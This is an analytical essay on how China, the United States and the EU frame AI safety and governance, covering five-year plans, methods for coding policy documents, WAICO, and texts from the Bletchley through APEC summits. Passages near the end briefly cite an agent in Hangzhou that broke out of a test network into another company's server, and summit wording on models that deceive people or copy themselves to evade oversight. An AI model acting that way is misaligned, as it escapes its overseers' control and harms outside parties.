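All three governments want AI to be safe without slowing it down much, but they want speed for different reasons. China's main reasons are productivity and self-reliance. Safety is the last of the fourteen numbered measures in the AI+ plan, where the State Council asks for an "inclusive and prudent approach" (包容审慎). Chinese officials use this phrase when they want regulators to leave new businesses room to grow. In another measure, the State Council asks for rules that tolerate trial and error in AI applications. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both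 words and practice.

The same is true of the Trump administration, which put removing regulation near the top of its Action Plan. On this question the Chinese and American strategies are closer to each other than to the EU's AI Act, whose opening article includes both a high level of protection and support for innovation.

China's position has nevertheless changed since 2021. The previous five-year plan referred only briefly to innovation in AI safety technology. The new one calls for managing risk throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Concordia AI traces this wording to Xi's remarks at the April 2025 Politburo session, so the plan puts his phrases into a text that the whole bureaucracy has to implement. The plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". The Chinese term translated as "AGI" (通用人工智能) can also mean "general-purpose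 AI", so this is weak evidence that Beijing is planning for AGI in the English sense.

Readers have disagreed about the plan's tone. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued" on AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed its confidence, and cites a promise of "extraordinary measures". The English translation has "unconventional measures", and the passage lists chips, machine tools, basic software and other weak points in China's supply chains, but not AI itself. The two impressions are compatible because the planners treat inputs that foreigners can cut off as urgent, and are calmer about models, which Chinese companies already make well. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) found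 a similar calm in the draft, which stressed the safe use of AI inside government.

China and the United States both want research on *interpretability*, the study of why a model produces a given output. China's five-year plan lists it among its priorities for AI research. The White House asked for breakthroughs in interpretability and control, because the armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can explain.

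### Coding the documents

What a close reading of a few strategies finds depends heavily on which passages the reader chooses. Researchers have tried to be more systematic by *coding* documents, which means marking each relevant passage with a topic from a fixed list. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, coded 44 documents (30 Chinese and 14 American) and extracted 430 quotations. They adapted the categories of AGORA, a database of AI policies, and added categories for dangerous capabilities and for the use of AI to improve safety. They collected the documents in April 2024 and left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own people.

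Two of the researchers then independently judged how closely American and Chinese understandings of each topic matched, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap means that most or all of the material matched, and "weak" overlap means that most of it showed different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
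| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The two sides agreed most on uncontroversial matters, such as the view that a product should work reliably, and they agreed more on risks than on methods. Privacy was the only risk on which the researchers found weak overlap, even though American documents discuss it at length and it is one of the few dangers that both the 2017 plan and the five-year plan name.

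The sample limits what the study can show about governments. Of the 241 Chinese quotations, 115 come from companies and only 82, about a third, from party or state bodies. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 come from the executive branch, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 features heavily. Much of the comparison is therefore between Chinese companies and an American administration that has left office. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the next month Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect continuity on technical standards and export controls.

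Earlier studies also reached mixed results. According to the review by Siddiqui and colleagues, the philosophers Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi found in 2022 that the Chinese and American governments both hoped to spread the benefits of AI fairly, but that American talk of democratic values was hard to reconcile with governing AI jointly with countries that have different political systems. In 2024, Chun and colleagues contrasted a market-driven American approach with a centralised Chinese one. The same year, Giardini and Fritz compared the two countries' rules and found real agreement on discrimination and cybersecurity, but also that American rules tended to prohibit specific practices where China required a licence.

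*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes a pioneering study that used computers to group twelve national strategies by their wording, and a later study that found significant differences between Chinese, European and American priorities. The early strategies were mostly about leadership and innovation, so the first studies had little material on safety to compare.

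### One code, different duties

Coding can show that officials in two countries write about the same topic, but not that they would set the same limits or want companies to do the same thing. For example, Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate overlap in the category "licensing or registration", which covers both Biden's order and China's filing system.

| | US order of 2023, now revoked | China's filing system |
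|---|---|---|
| Who had or has to report | Developers whose training run exceeds 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Providers of public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people |
| What they report | Training plans, ownership and protection of the model's weights, results of safety tests | Details of the algorithm and a security assessment |
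| Purpose | To warn the government about powerful models | To let the regulator check a service before the public uses it |

Under Biden's order, a laboratory that trained a very large model for use only by its own researchers would have had to report the training run and its test results to the Commerce Department. In China, the same laboratory would have nothing to file, because it offers no service to the public.

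In China, a small company that adapts a free model into a companion chatbot and offers it to millions of people must file and pass the assessment. Under the American order, the same company would have had no obligations to the government, because adapting a small model takes far less computing power than the threshold.

A large company with a popular chatbot would have had to report under both the American and Chinese systems, but with different information for each. American officials wanted to know whether thieves could steal the model's weights and whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) asks how the service handles forbidden content, among other things.

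The EU's AI Act would receive the same code and add a third rule. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would count as a systemic risk in the EU, would have fallen below the general American threshold, and would fall under the CAC's rules only if the public could use it. Negotiators starting from a finding of "moderate overlap on registration" would still have to agree on what to measure before discussing a threshold.

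The category of dangerous capabilities also has different meanings in China and the United States. CAICT tested models for knowledge of hazardous chemicals, but at first classified this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The test measured whether a model would produce a forbidden answer. Biden's order focused on how much a model would help someone make a weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet. A model that recites a dangerous fact from a textbook might fail the Chinese test but raise little concern under the American order. CAICT later renamed the category to refer to "red lines", which suggests that its view was changing.

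### Counting words

Word counts are even easier to misread than coding, though they look more objective. Concordia AI counted 30 mentions of AI in the five-year plan, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence* counted more than 50 in the draft. The legislature is unlikely to have removed twenty mentions in a week, so the two probably counted different things. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) reports 52 mentions of international cooperation in American material and 38 in European material. This doesn't show that the United States is keener on international rules than the European Union, because a mention can be a promise, a refusal or a heading.

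Translation also makes *anquan* hard to track in English. The Chinese text of the AI+ plan uses the word twelve times. CSET's translation renders it as "security" or "secure" seven times, "safe" or "safety" three times, and "safety and security" twice. A search of the English for "security" would also find "public security management", where the Chinese uses *zhi'an* (治安), a different word that refers to policing.

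The plan's main passage on AI risk is headed "Boost security capability levels", although it covers invented facts and biased algorithms, which English speakers would call safety problems. A coder who read only the English translation might classify it as cybersecurity. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided this by having researchers fluent in Chinese read the originals, though they still had to fit what they read into categories designed in English.

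Even an accurate count of *anquan* would mix different subjects. Only six of the twelve uses are about making AI itself, or its use, safe. Five are about AI as a tool for keeping order, preventing accidents or protecting the state, and one is about the supply of computing power.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to get past simple counts by measuring which words appear near "safety" in Chinese, American and European policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of fifteen words through each set of texts and noted which words fell into it together. For each pair of words they calculated a score:

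score = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y)

p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and p(x,y) is the share that contains both. The score is 1 if the words appear only together, 0 if they appear together as often as chance would predict, and −1 if they never appear together.

| Texts | Closest word to "safety" or *anquan* | Score | Windows with that word | Of these, windows that also contain "safety" or *anquan* |
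|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| US | robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| China | stability (稳定) | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

From these results, Guo and Zhang argue that Europe treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to optimise, and China treats it as infrastructure to keep stable. They say the three use the same word for different things, so technical adjustments cannot reconcile their rules. They call this "structural incommensurability".

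There is little evidence for the theory. A word that occurs once falls into fifteen successive windows, so "robustness" apparently occurs only once in the American texts, right next to "safety". That may be a single list of adjectives and nouns, which is too little to support a claim about how the United States understands AI safety. "Stability" seems to occur about nine times in the Chinese texts. "Health" occurs at least 65 times in the European ones, which is a sounder basis, but the AI Act repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights" throughout, so the score may reflect a legal formula more than a way of thinking.

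The Chinese and European scores are also hard to compare. Guo and Zhang count *anquan* as one word but "safety" and "security" as two. Their figures imply that *anquan* appears in more than a third of all the Chinese windows, which limits how strongly any word can be associated with it. "Rights and interests" (权益) appears only in windows that contain *anquan*, yet it scores just 0.225, almost the same as "stability". The scores are therefore about as good evidence that Chinese regulators associate *anquan* with people's rights as that they associate it with stability.

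Their broader picture of China is more convincing because other evidence supports it. The most influential words in the Chinese network concern content and labelling, which fits what the binding rules require. Countries with different administrative habits can still agree. A Chinese regulator could test a model for weapons knowledge as forbidden content, an American agency could do so as a matter of national security, and both could agree on which answers a model must never give.

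## Development, equality and AI for good

When Chinese diplomats talk to developing countries about AI, they stress unequal access most. A few countries have the chips, models and experts, and the rest may never catch up. China set out most of the vocabulary it uses to discuss this problem in October 2023, shortly before Britain held a summit on the dangers of frontier AI.

| Term | Meaning | International term it answers |
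|---|---|---|
| 平等发展和利用人工智能的权利 ("equal rights to develop and use AI") | Every state may build and use AI, whatever its size or political system | Export controls and non-proliferation, which make access depend on trust |
| 能力建设 ("capacity-building") | Training, advice and equipment that help poorer countries use and regulate AI | The same term in UN development work, adopted unchanged |
| 智能鸿沟 ("intelligence divide") | The gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't | "Digital divide", the gap in access to computers and the internet, here adapted |
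| 向善普惠 ("for good and for all") | AI should do good, and its benefits should reach everyone | "AI for Good", a UN agency's summit series since 2017, and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" |
| 技术垄断 ("technological monopolies") and 以意识形态划线 ("drawing ideological lines") | No country should use its technical lead or its alliances to hold others back | "National security" and "democratic values" |
| 联合国主渠道 (the UN as "main channel") | States should make the rules where all of them have a seat | The G7, the AI safety summits and the network of safety institutes |

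The equal right to AI is the boldest of these terms because it belongs to states. The UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development gives the right to development to individuals and peoples. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer model, since it recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, but members without nuclear weapons must promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. The equal right to AI in Chinese official discourse has no such conditions, so a state could claim it without showing that it can keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it.

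"For good and for all" is the friendliest-sounding term and the vaguest. Nobody opposes AI for good, so the phrase is easy to agree to but of little use for settling a dispute. The Chinese word for the "for all" part, *puhui* (普惠), also appears in the term for "inclusive finance", which means banking for poor households and small firms. The English wording still varies. In October 2026, Xinhua reported that Wang Yi wanted AI to be "inclusive, beneficial, for the positive and for good".

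### From an initiative to a UN resolution

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later China put it on the UN record with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023).

Much of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is about safety. Only two of the eleven proposals in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official English text are mainly about development and equality. One sets out countries' equal right to develop and use AI and calls for AI technology to be made available "under open-source terms". It also opposes ideological lines, exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", China's usual term for foreign sanctions and export controls. The other calls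 for aid and a greater voice for developing countries, and supports talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

The English version is milder than the Chinese. In English, China opposes groups formed "to obstruct other countries from developing AI". In Chinese, the obstruction is "malicious" (恶意阻挠), and so is the disruption of supply chains (恶意阻断). The English version therefore leaves out the accusation that foreign governments intend the harm their policies cause.

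In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on civilian uses of AI, both by consensus. The United States led the first, in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. That resolution calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law, but also to close digital divides and help developing countries. China led the second, in July, on capacity-building, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it.

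The American and Chinese resolutions differ less than the two governments do. Both texts include capacity-building and trustworthy AI, and each government supported the other's resolution. The main Chinese addition is a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Beijing can read this as a criticism of American limits on chip sales. Washington supported the resolution and kept the limits, so it evidently read the phrase differently or thought it harmless.

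China published the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House released its own AI plan. One of the Chinese plan's thirteen points is safety governance, which includes risk assessments, sharing information on threats, and emergency response. Most of the others are about innovation, infrastructure, data, industry and aid. The AI+ International Cooperation Initiative followed at the UN in September. Sheehan and Singer describe it as a "relatively vague" call for other countries to spread AI through their economies the way China does under its domestic AI+ plan.

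In July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that Global Times published in English as Xi's *Full text* (2026). He listed what China had done since the Initiative: the July 2024 resolution, a capacity-building plan, the AI+ initiative, and a new international organisation. All four are mainly about cooperation and development. He did not list the 2025 Action Plan, the only recent text with a full section on safety.

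Xi's wording was also softer than in 2023. He did not mention equal rights to AI, ideological lines, technological monopolies or coercive measures. He opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and warned of "new historical injustice" in AI. The change may be because China was preparing for AI talks with the United States, or because he was hosting a conference and had reason to be polite. He still objected to American controls. Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) connected his remark to the restrictions on advanced chips that Washington justifies on national security grounds.

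He made this objection in the same paragraph as his call to keep AI "always under human control". If a government quotes the call as proof of shared concern, China is likely to respond by quoting the objection.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the signatories were China, twelve other Asian countries, ten African countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. That accounts for all 29, so neither the United States nor any member of the European Union was among them. Others joined two weeks later, including Vietnam, Brunei, Togo, Sudan and Iran, according to Fudan University's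 *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

By November WAICO had 38 founding members. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and the Foreign Ministry said China was the first to do so. Three days later, according to Xinhua, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was still promising to bring the organisation into actual operation (实体化运行). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

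*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the agreement's aims, which include the "healthy, orderly development" of AI "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xi used almost the same words about China's own AI at the April 2025 Politburo session. The principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" is the standard slogan of the Belt and Road programme. Brazil, Laos and other countries have thus signed a treaty whose aims repeat official Chinese wording.

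WAICO also fits awkwardly with the demand for a central UN role. In 2023 China wanted talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is an independent organisation that China proposed and hosts, and China is the depositary of its treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence helped China present WAICO as an addition to the UN's work. Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026) reports that Guo was still calling the UN the "main channel" for AI governance in September 2026.

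### Why China says export controls make AI less safe

No official text sets out the whole argument in order, but the Initiative and Xi's speech contain its main parts:

1. AI is becoming a main source of economic growth, so countries without it will fall further behind.
2. Falling behind is itself a danger, because a country that cannot build or examine AI depends on foreigners and has little say over the rules.
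3. Technological monopolies and export controls widen the gap.
4. Governments that impose such controls put their own security above that of others.
5. Controls made in the name of security therefore make the world less secure, and cooperation makes it safer.

The conclusion sounds more natural in Chinese than in English because *anquan* covers secure supply as well as freedom from accidents. A country that suddenly cannot buy chips has, by definition, lost some *anquan*. An English-speaking safety researcher would ask how a chip shortage makes any AI system more likely to cause harm.

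The second premise can meet that demand in some cases. Suppose a small country's health ministry buys a foreign chatbot for rural clinics, and nobody in the ministry can test it in the local language. Patients may get dangerous advice for months before anyone notices. Training a few local testers would make the system safer in the ordinary English sense. The Initiative mentions a gap in "governance capacity" as well as in AI, so it seems meant to cover cases like this.

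The third premise is weaker. American chip controls mainly target China, and most poor countries lack the money, electricity and engineers for large data centres whether or not they may buy the chips. The best evidence for China's claim was a Biden administration rule, issued in January 2025, that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it four months later. Lifting the remaining controls would help Chinese companies first, and would help poor countries only if those companies passed on the benefit.

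China is also badly placed to argue the fourth premise, because few governments have stretched the concept of national security further than China has in its own doctrine. It also restricts technology exports, and in 2020 it added the kind of recommendation software behind TikTok to its list of controlled technologies. This suggests that China objects more to being the target of American controls than to the practice itself, though it doesn't make those controls wise.

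### Inequality and catastrophe

Critics reply that unequal access and catastrophic risk are different kinds of problem. Inequality builds up over years, and governments can reduce it later with money and training, whereas the harm from an engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody can stop might be irreversible. Calling both "AI risk" also lets a government claim to be working on safety when it is building data centres.

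A defender of the Chinese position could answer that exclusion from AI is already causing harm, while the catastrophe may never happen. If AI helps doctors find tuberculosis earlier, people in countries without it will die of a treatable disease, and those deaths are irreversible too. Guterres gave another reason at the Shanghai conference when he said that a technology that will shape everyone's future "cannot be governed by a handful of countries".

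The critics are right that inequality and AI safety are different kinds of problem, but that does not make inequality less important. Progress on one should not be treated as progress on the other. Giving a country more computing power will not make anyone's AI easier to switch off, although teaching its regulators to test models might, at least for the systems that country uses.

China's aid is mostly for using AI. In July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, joint centres for AI applications with six regional groups, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. The training places come to 1,000 a year, or about eight for each of the roughly 130 countries in the main UN group of developing states. Some of the courses may cover regulation, but the joint centres and the weather system are about using AI. The weather system could save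 many lives, but it does not address loss of control over AI.

### Exports and influence

The language of equality also suits China's commercial interests. Chinese developers compete mainly through cheap open-source models, and at a UN dialogue in July 2026 Beijing presented those models as a public good, according to TNW. A country whose hospitals and schools depend on these models is likely to keep using Chinese software and advice.

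Technical standards could matter even more. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising standards first among WAICO's functions, followed by making systems work together and supporting open-source software. If members settle on Chinese standards, Chinese products will already comply. As early as November 2023, a senior CAC official suggested using the Initiative as a guiding framework for standards, according to SESEC.

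Spreading open models may also have a political effect. Colville's small test suggested that Chinese models give users abroad the Party's line on Uyghur culture and Taiwan. If so, an organisation that spreads open models would spread those answers too, unless local developers retrained the models.

China's offer can still be useful to other countries even if it is self-interested. The United States also wants other countries to buy its AI, and the Trump administration has a programme to export American chips, models and software as a package. A Tanzanian ministry can reasonably prefer two suppliers to one. Open weights also give a buyer some independence, because it can run the model on its own computers and keep using it if relations with China deteriorate. Standards are the stronger worry, because a country can replace a model in a few weeks but may need years to change the rules its whole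 industry follows.

### Wider access and dangerous knowledge

China's development agenda conflicts with its safety advice most directly over open-source release. The Initiative calls for AI technology to be made available under open-source terms. Two years later, the revised AI Safety Governance Framework warned of criminals who retrain open models. A model released openly so that a university in Lagos can use it is also available to those criminals.

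Chinese officials can reply that the Initiative also calls for joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised crime. They can add that most capacity-building is harmless. A weather model won't help anyone make a nerve agent, and training courses don't require a company to release its most capable system.

That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it requires a line between models that are safe to share and models that are not, and neither the Initiative nor Xi's 2026 speech has one. The equal right makes the line harder to draw, because any state refused a powerful model could complain of discrimination. The nuclear treaty dealt with this problem through inspections, which China has not proposed for AI in either text.

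Both vocabularies appeared when China and the United States agreed to hold talks. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the US Treasury Secretary expected to discuss uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. When asked about the talks, Guo called them an important pathway to "AI for good and for all". His phrase can include the American agenda without committing China to any item on it.

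### What developing countries have done with the offer

Many countries support the Chinese vocabulary when doing so requires little commitment. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the 2024 resolution, but only 38 had joined WAICO by November 2026, about a fifth of the UN's members. The comparison is a little unfair, because ratifying a treaty takes time and WAICO was only four months old, but most developing countries had not signed.

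Countries joined WAICO for different reasons. According to Xinhua, Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership and thought that WAICO could become a leading institution. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW from a Reuters report was more guarded, saying that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". But the diplomat also acknowledged that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia with its capacity-building work, so the offer has some appeal.

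In November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO as well, in an article in the *People's Daily*. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, says observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect AI and chip supply chains from China. Beijing gave up nothing by making the invitation, because if Washington ignores it, China can still say that WAICO is not one of the exclusive groups it opposes.

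Iran has gone furthest in using the vocabulary for its own purposes. At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing in November, an Iranian diplomat warned that "unilateral coercive measures" widen the technology gap, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The phrase appears in the 2023 Initiative, but Xi left it out of his July speech. The diplomat also condemned American and Israeli military use of AI, and another Iranian official proposed a department for AI ethics. Iran also demanded fair and affordable access to computing power, which Xi had not promised in July.

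## What China signed at the AI summits and the United Nations

China chooses the wording of its own initiatives, but when it negotiates a text with other governments, it has to accept their wording, persuade them to change it, or decline to join. Between November 2023 and November 2026, it faced that choice at four AI summits, in the UN General Assembly, and at a summit of APEC, a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific.

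None of the resulting texts is legally binding, and most involve no signature. The host of an AI summit publishes a list of the countries that support the declaration. APEC adopts texts by consensus, so any member can block one. The General Assembly can vote on resolutions, but it often adopts them without a vote.

| Text | China | United States | Main safety phrase | What China did with the phrase |
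|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Accepted it |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | "evade human oversight" | Avoided it |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Accepted it |
| UN resolution on a scientific panel and a dialogue, August 2025 | Adopted without a vote | Adopted without a vote | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Accepted it |
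| UN vote on the panel's members, February 2026 | For | Against | None | Not applicable |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | "secure, trustworthy and robust" | Accepted it |
| APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook, November 2026 | Yes, as host | Yes | "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies" | Proposed broader wording that named AI, then accepted this |

### From catastrophe to impact

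The Bletchley Declaration contains the strongest warning that both China and the United States accepted. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". By signing the declaration, China accepted the concepts of frontier AI, alignment and loss of control in senses close to the English ones, ten months before TC260 published the first version of its Framework.

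In his opening speech, China's delegate, vice science minister Wu Zhaohui, said that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI. This principle came from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier. The summit's declaration supports capacity-building in developing countries but does not include an equal right to AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release.

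At Seoul six months later, ten countries and the European Union issued a leaders' declaration without China. China took part in the ministers' meeting the next day but is not listed among the 27 countries that, along with the European Union, endorsed the ministerial statement. The ministers described the risks more specifically than the governments at Bletchley had. They included models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models with a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also wanted to identify thresholds at which such risks become severe.

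Beijing does not seem to have explained publicly why it stayed off the list. It probably did not object to naming the dangers, because four months later TC260 included weapons knowledge and AI escaping human control in its Framework. It more likely objected to the thresholds, since the Chinese companies' commitments of December 2024 left them out too. The setting may have mattered more than either, because the Seoul texts promoted cooperation between AI safety institutes when China had none, and the leaders had linked AI governance to "democratic values".

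The names of the later summits reflect their different priorities. After Britain's AI Safety Summit, France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. According to Concordia AI, China was among more than 60 signatories in Paris of a statement that mainly promoted AI development. The statement treated safety and trust as conditions for getting the most out of AI, and had no term equivalent to "catastrophic" harm.

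The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security.

China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a member of the Politburo, as Xi's "special representative". He called for international cooperation that promotes development while safeguarding AI security, and he cited Xi's Initiative. The agreed statement was close enough to this position that he did not have to justify it at home. Concordia AI considers his rank a significant step up from that of the vice minister China sent to Bletchley. But this summit's statement was weaker on safety than Bletchley's, so the choice of a more senior delegate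 is better evidence of interest in AI diplomacy than of worry about catastrophe.

At the New Delhi summit, nearly ninety countries and international organisations, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration that called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and relied on voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government still endorsed the declaration, evidently because it did not regard the text as global governance.

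Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of supporters roughly tripled and the declarations' warnings became much weaker. China benefited from this change because it prefers to discuss access and development, but it was not the main cause. France and India had good reasons of their own to talk less about catastrophe. France wanted investment in European AI, and India wanted developing countries to have a larger share of the technology.

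The change also left negotiators with fewer useful terms. One example is the case of the agent in Hangzhou that broke out of a test network and into another company's server. A government that wanted to raise the case with China could cite the Bletchley passage on unintended issues of control. The Seoul wording on evading human oversight would fit better, but China never endorsed it. The Paris and New Delhi texts support only a general complaint that the agent was not trustworthy, and the laboratory could reply that it had already closed the gap.

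### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two bodies on civilian AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties that first took place in Geneva in July 2026.

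The resolution's topics for the Dialogue include "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase China had already accepted in the American-led resolution of March 2024. They also include open-source models and gaps in countries' AI capacities, both among China's own priorities, as well as human rights and human oversight. China could therefore promote its open models in Geneva, but others could ask about human rights and oversight.

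The United States did not force a vote on the resolution in 2025, but it forced one on the panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China voted in favour, as did many American allies. Two Chinese experts received seats, including Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. Two Americans also received seats.

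China's vote fits its long-standing demand that the UN be the "main channel" for AI governance, and it had few short-term consequences for China because the panel can't inspect a Chinese laboratory or order it to stop a project. But the vote carried some risk, because China does not control what the panel's 40 scientists will write. If they concluded that models from several countries, including China, can deceive their developers, Beijing would find it hard to dismiss a panel it voted for.

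### What China proposed for Shenzhen

China chaired APEC in 2026, so it wrote the first draft, which it does not usually do. The slides it presented to senior officials in May, APEC's *Cooperation in Digital Economy and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), outline a six-part leaders' document on the digital economy and AI. The first five parts deal with growth, connectivity, business, data and people's well-being. The sixth is "Healthy Development and Risks Management", and its focus is "Secure and reliable development of AI". Safety has its own part but comes last, as it did among the measures in China's AI+ plan.

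There was reason to expect the other members to agree. In 2025, in South Korea, leaders of the same economies had adopted an AI initiative that used the term openly, beginning with "AI's potential to fundamentally reshape economies worldwide" (APEC, 2025). The Trump administration was already in office and did not block it. In July 2026, a forum that the CAC hosted in Chengdu issued a statement on the "secure development and deployment of AI", according to APEC's *APEC High-Level Forum Issued Statement on AI Development in the Asia-Pacific* (2026).

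APEC ministers met in Chengdu the same week. CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI* reports that they supported trusted open-source AI "with appropriate security safeguards". This wording is more careful than that of Xi's 2023 Initiative, which called for AI to be made available on open-source terms without mentioning safeguards in the same passage.

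In late August, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told senior officials about plans for "outcome documents on AI and the digital economy" and a "Shenzhen Declaration" (Ma, 2026, *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu at the Opening Session*). China was to circulate a first draft of the declaration in late September.

On 16 November, two days before the summit, the separate AI text was still a Chinese proposal. EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) reports that, according to APEC, the draft encouraged the use of AI in health care, education and energy and called for safe and trusted development. The Egyptian news site El Balad (2026) adds that the draft addressed the risks of unsafe development. On 17 November, Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the senior officials' meeting, said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI and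 discussed its "safe deployment and responsible application", according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*.

### What 21 economies adopted

The leaders adopted the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* and a companion APEC statement on using new technology to create jobs and prosperity on 19 November. China's AI text seems to have become the companion statement, since that statement still covers health care, education and energy. The table compares the May outline and Ma's remarks with the two adopted texts.

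| Subject | China's wording | Adopted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the main text | "Shenzhen Declaration" | "Shenzhen Outlook" |
| Title of the second text | "Digital Economy & AI for Innovative Growth" | "Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity" |
| Unequal access | "digital and AI divides" | "digital divides" |
| Conditions for business | "open, fair, non-discriminatory, sustainable and inclusive" | "market-oriented and innovation-driven" |
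| Safety | "Secure and reliable development of AI" | "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes" |

In the Outlook's section on innovation and throughout the second document, "AI" appears only in the name of the 2025 initiative. Everywhere else the leaders refer to "digital and emerging technologies", which sometimes makes the English strange. The second document mentions "digital and emerging technologies literacy" and a "digital and emerging technologies transition", where "AI literacy" and "the AI transition" would be more natural. China had even scheduled a workshop on "AI literacy" in July. The most likely explanation is that negotiators replaced "AI" throughout at a late stage.

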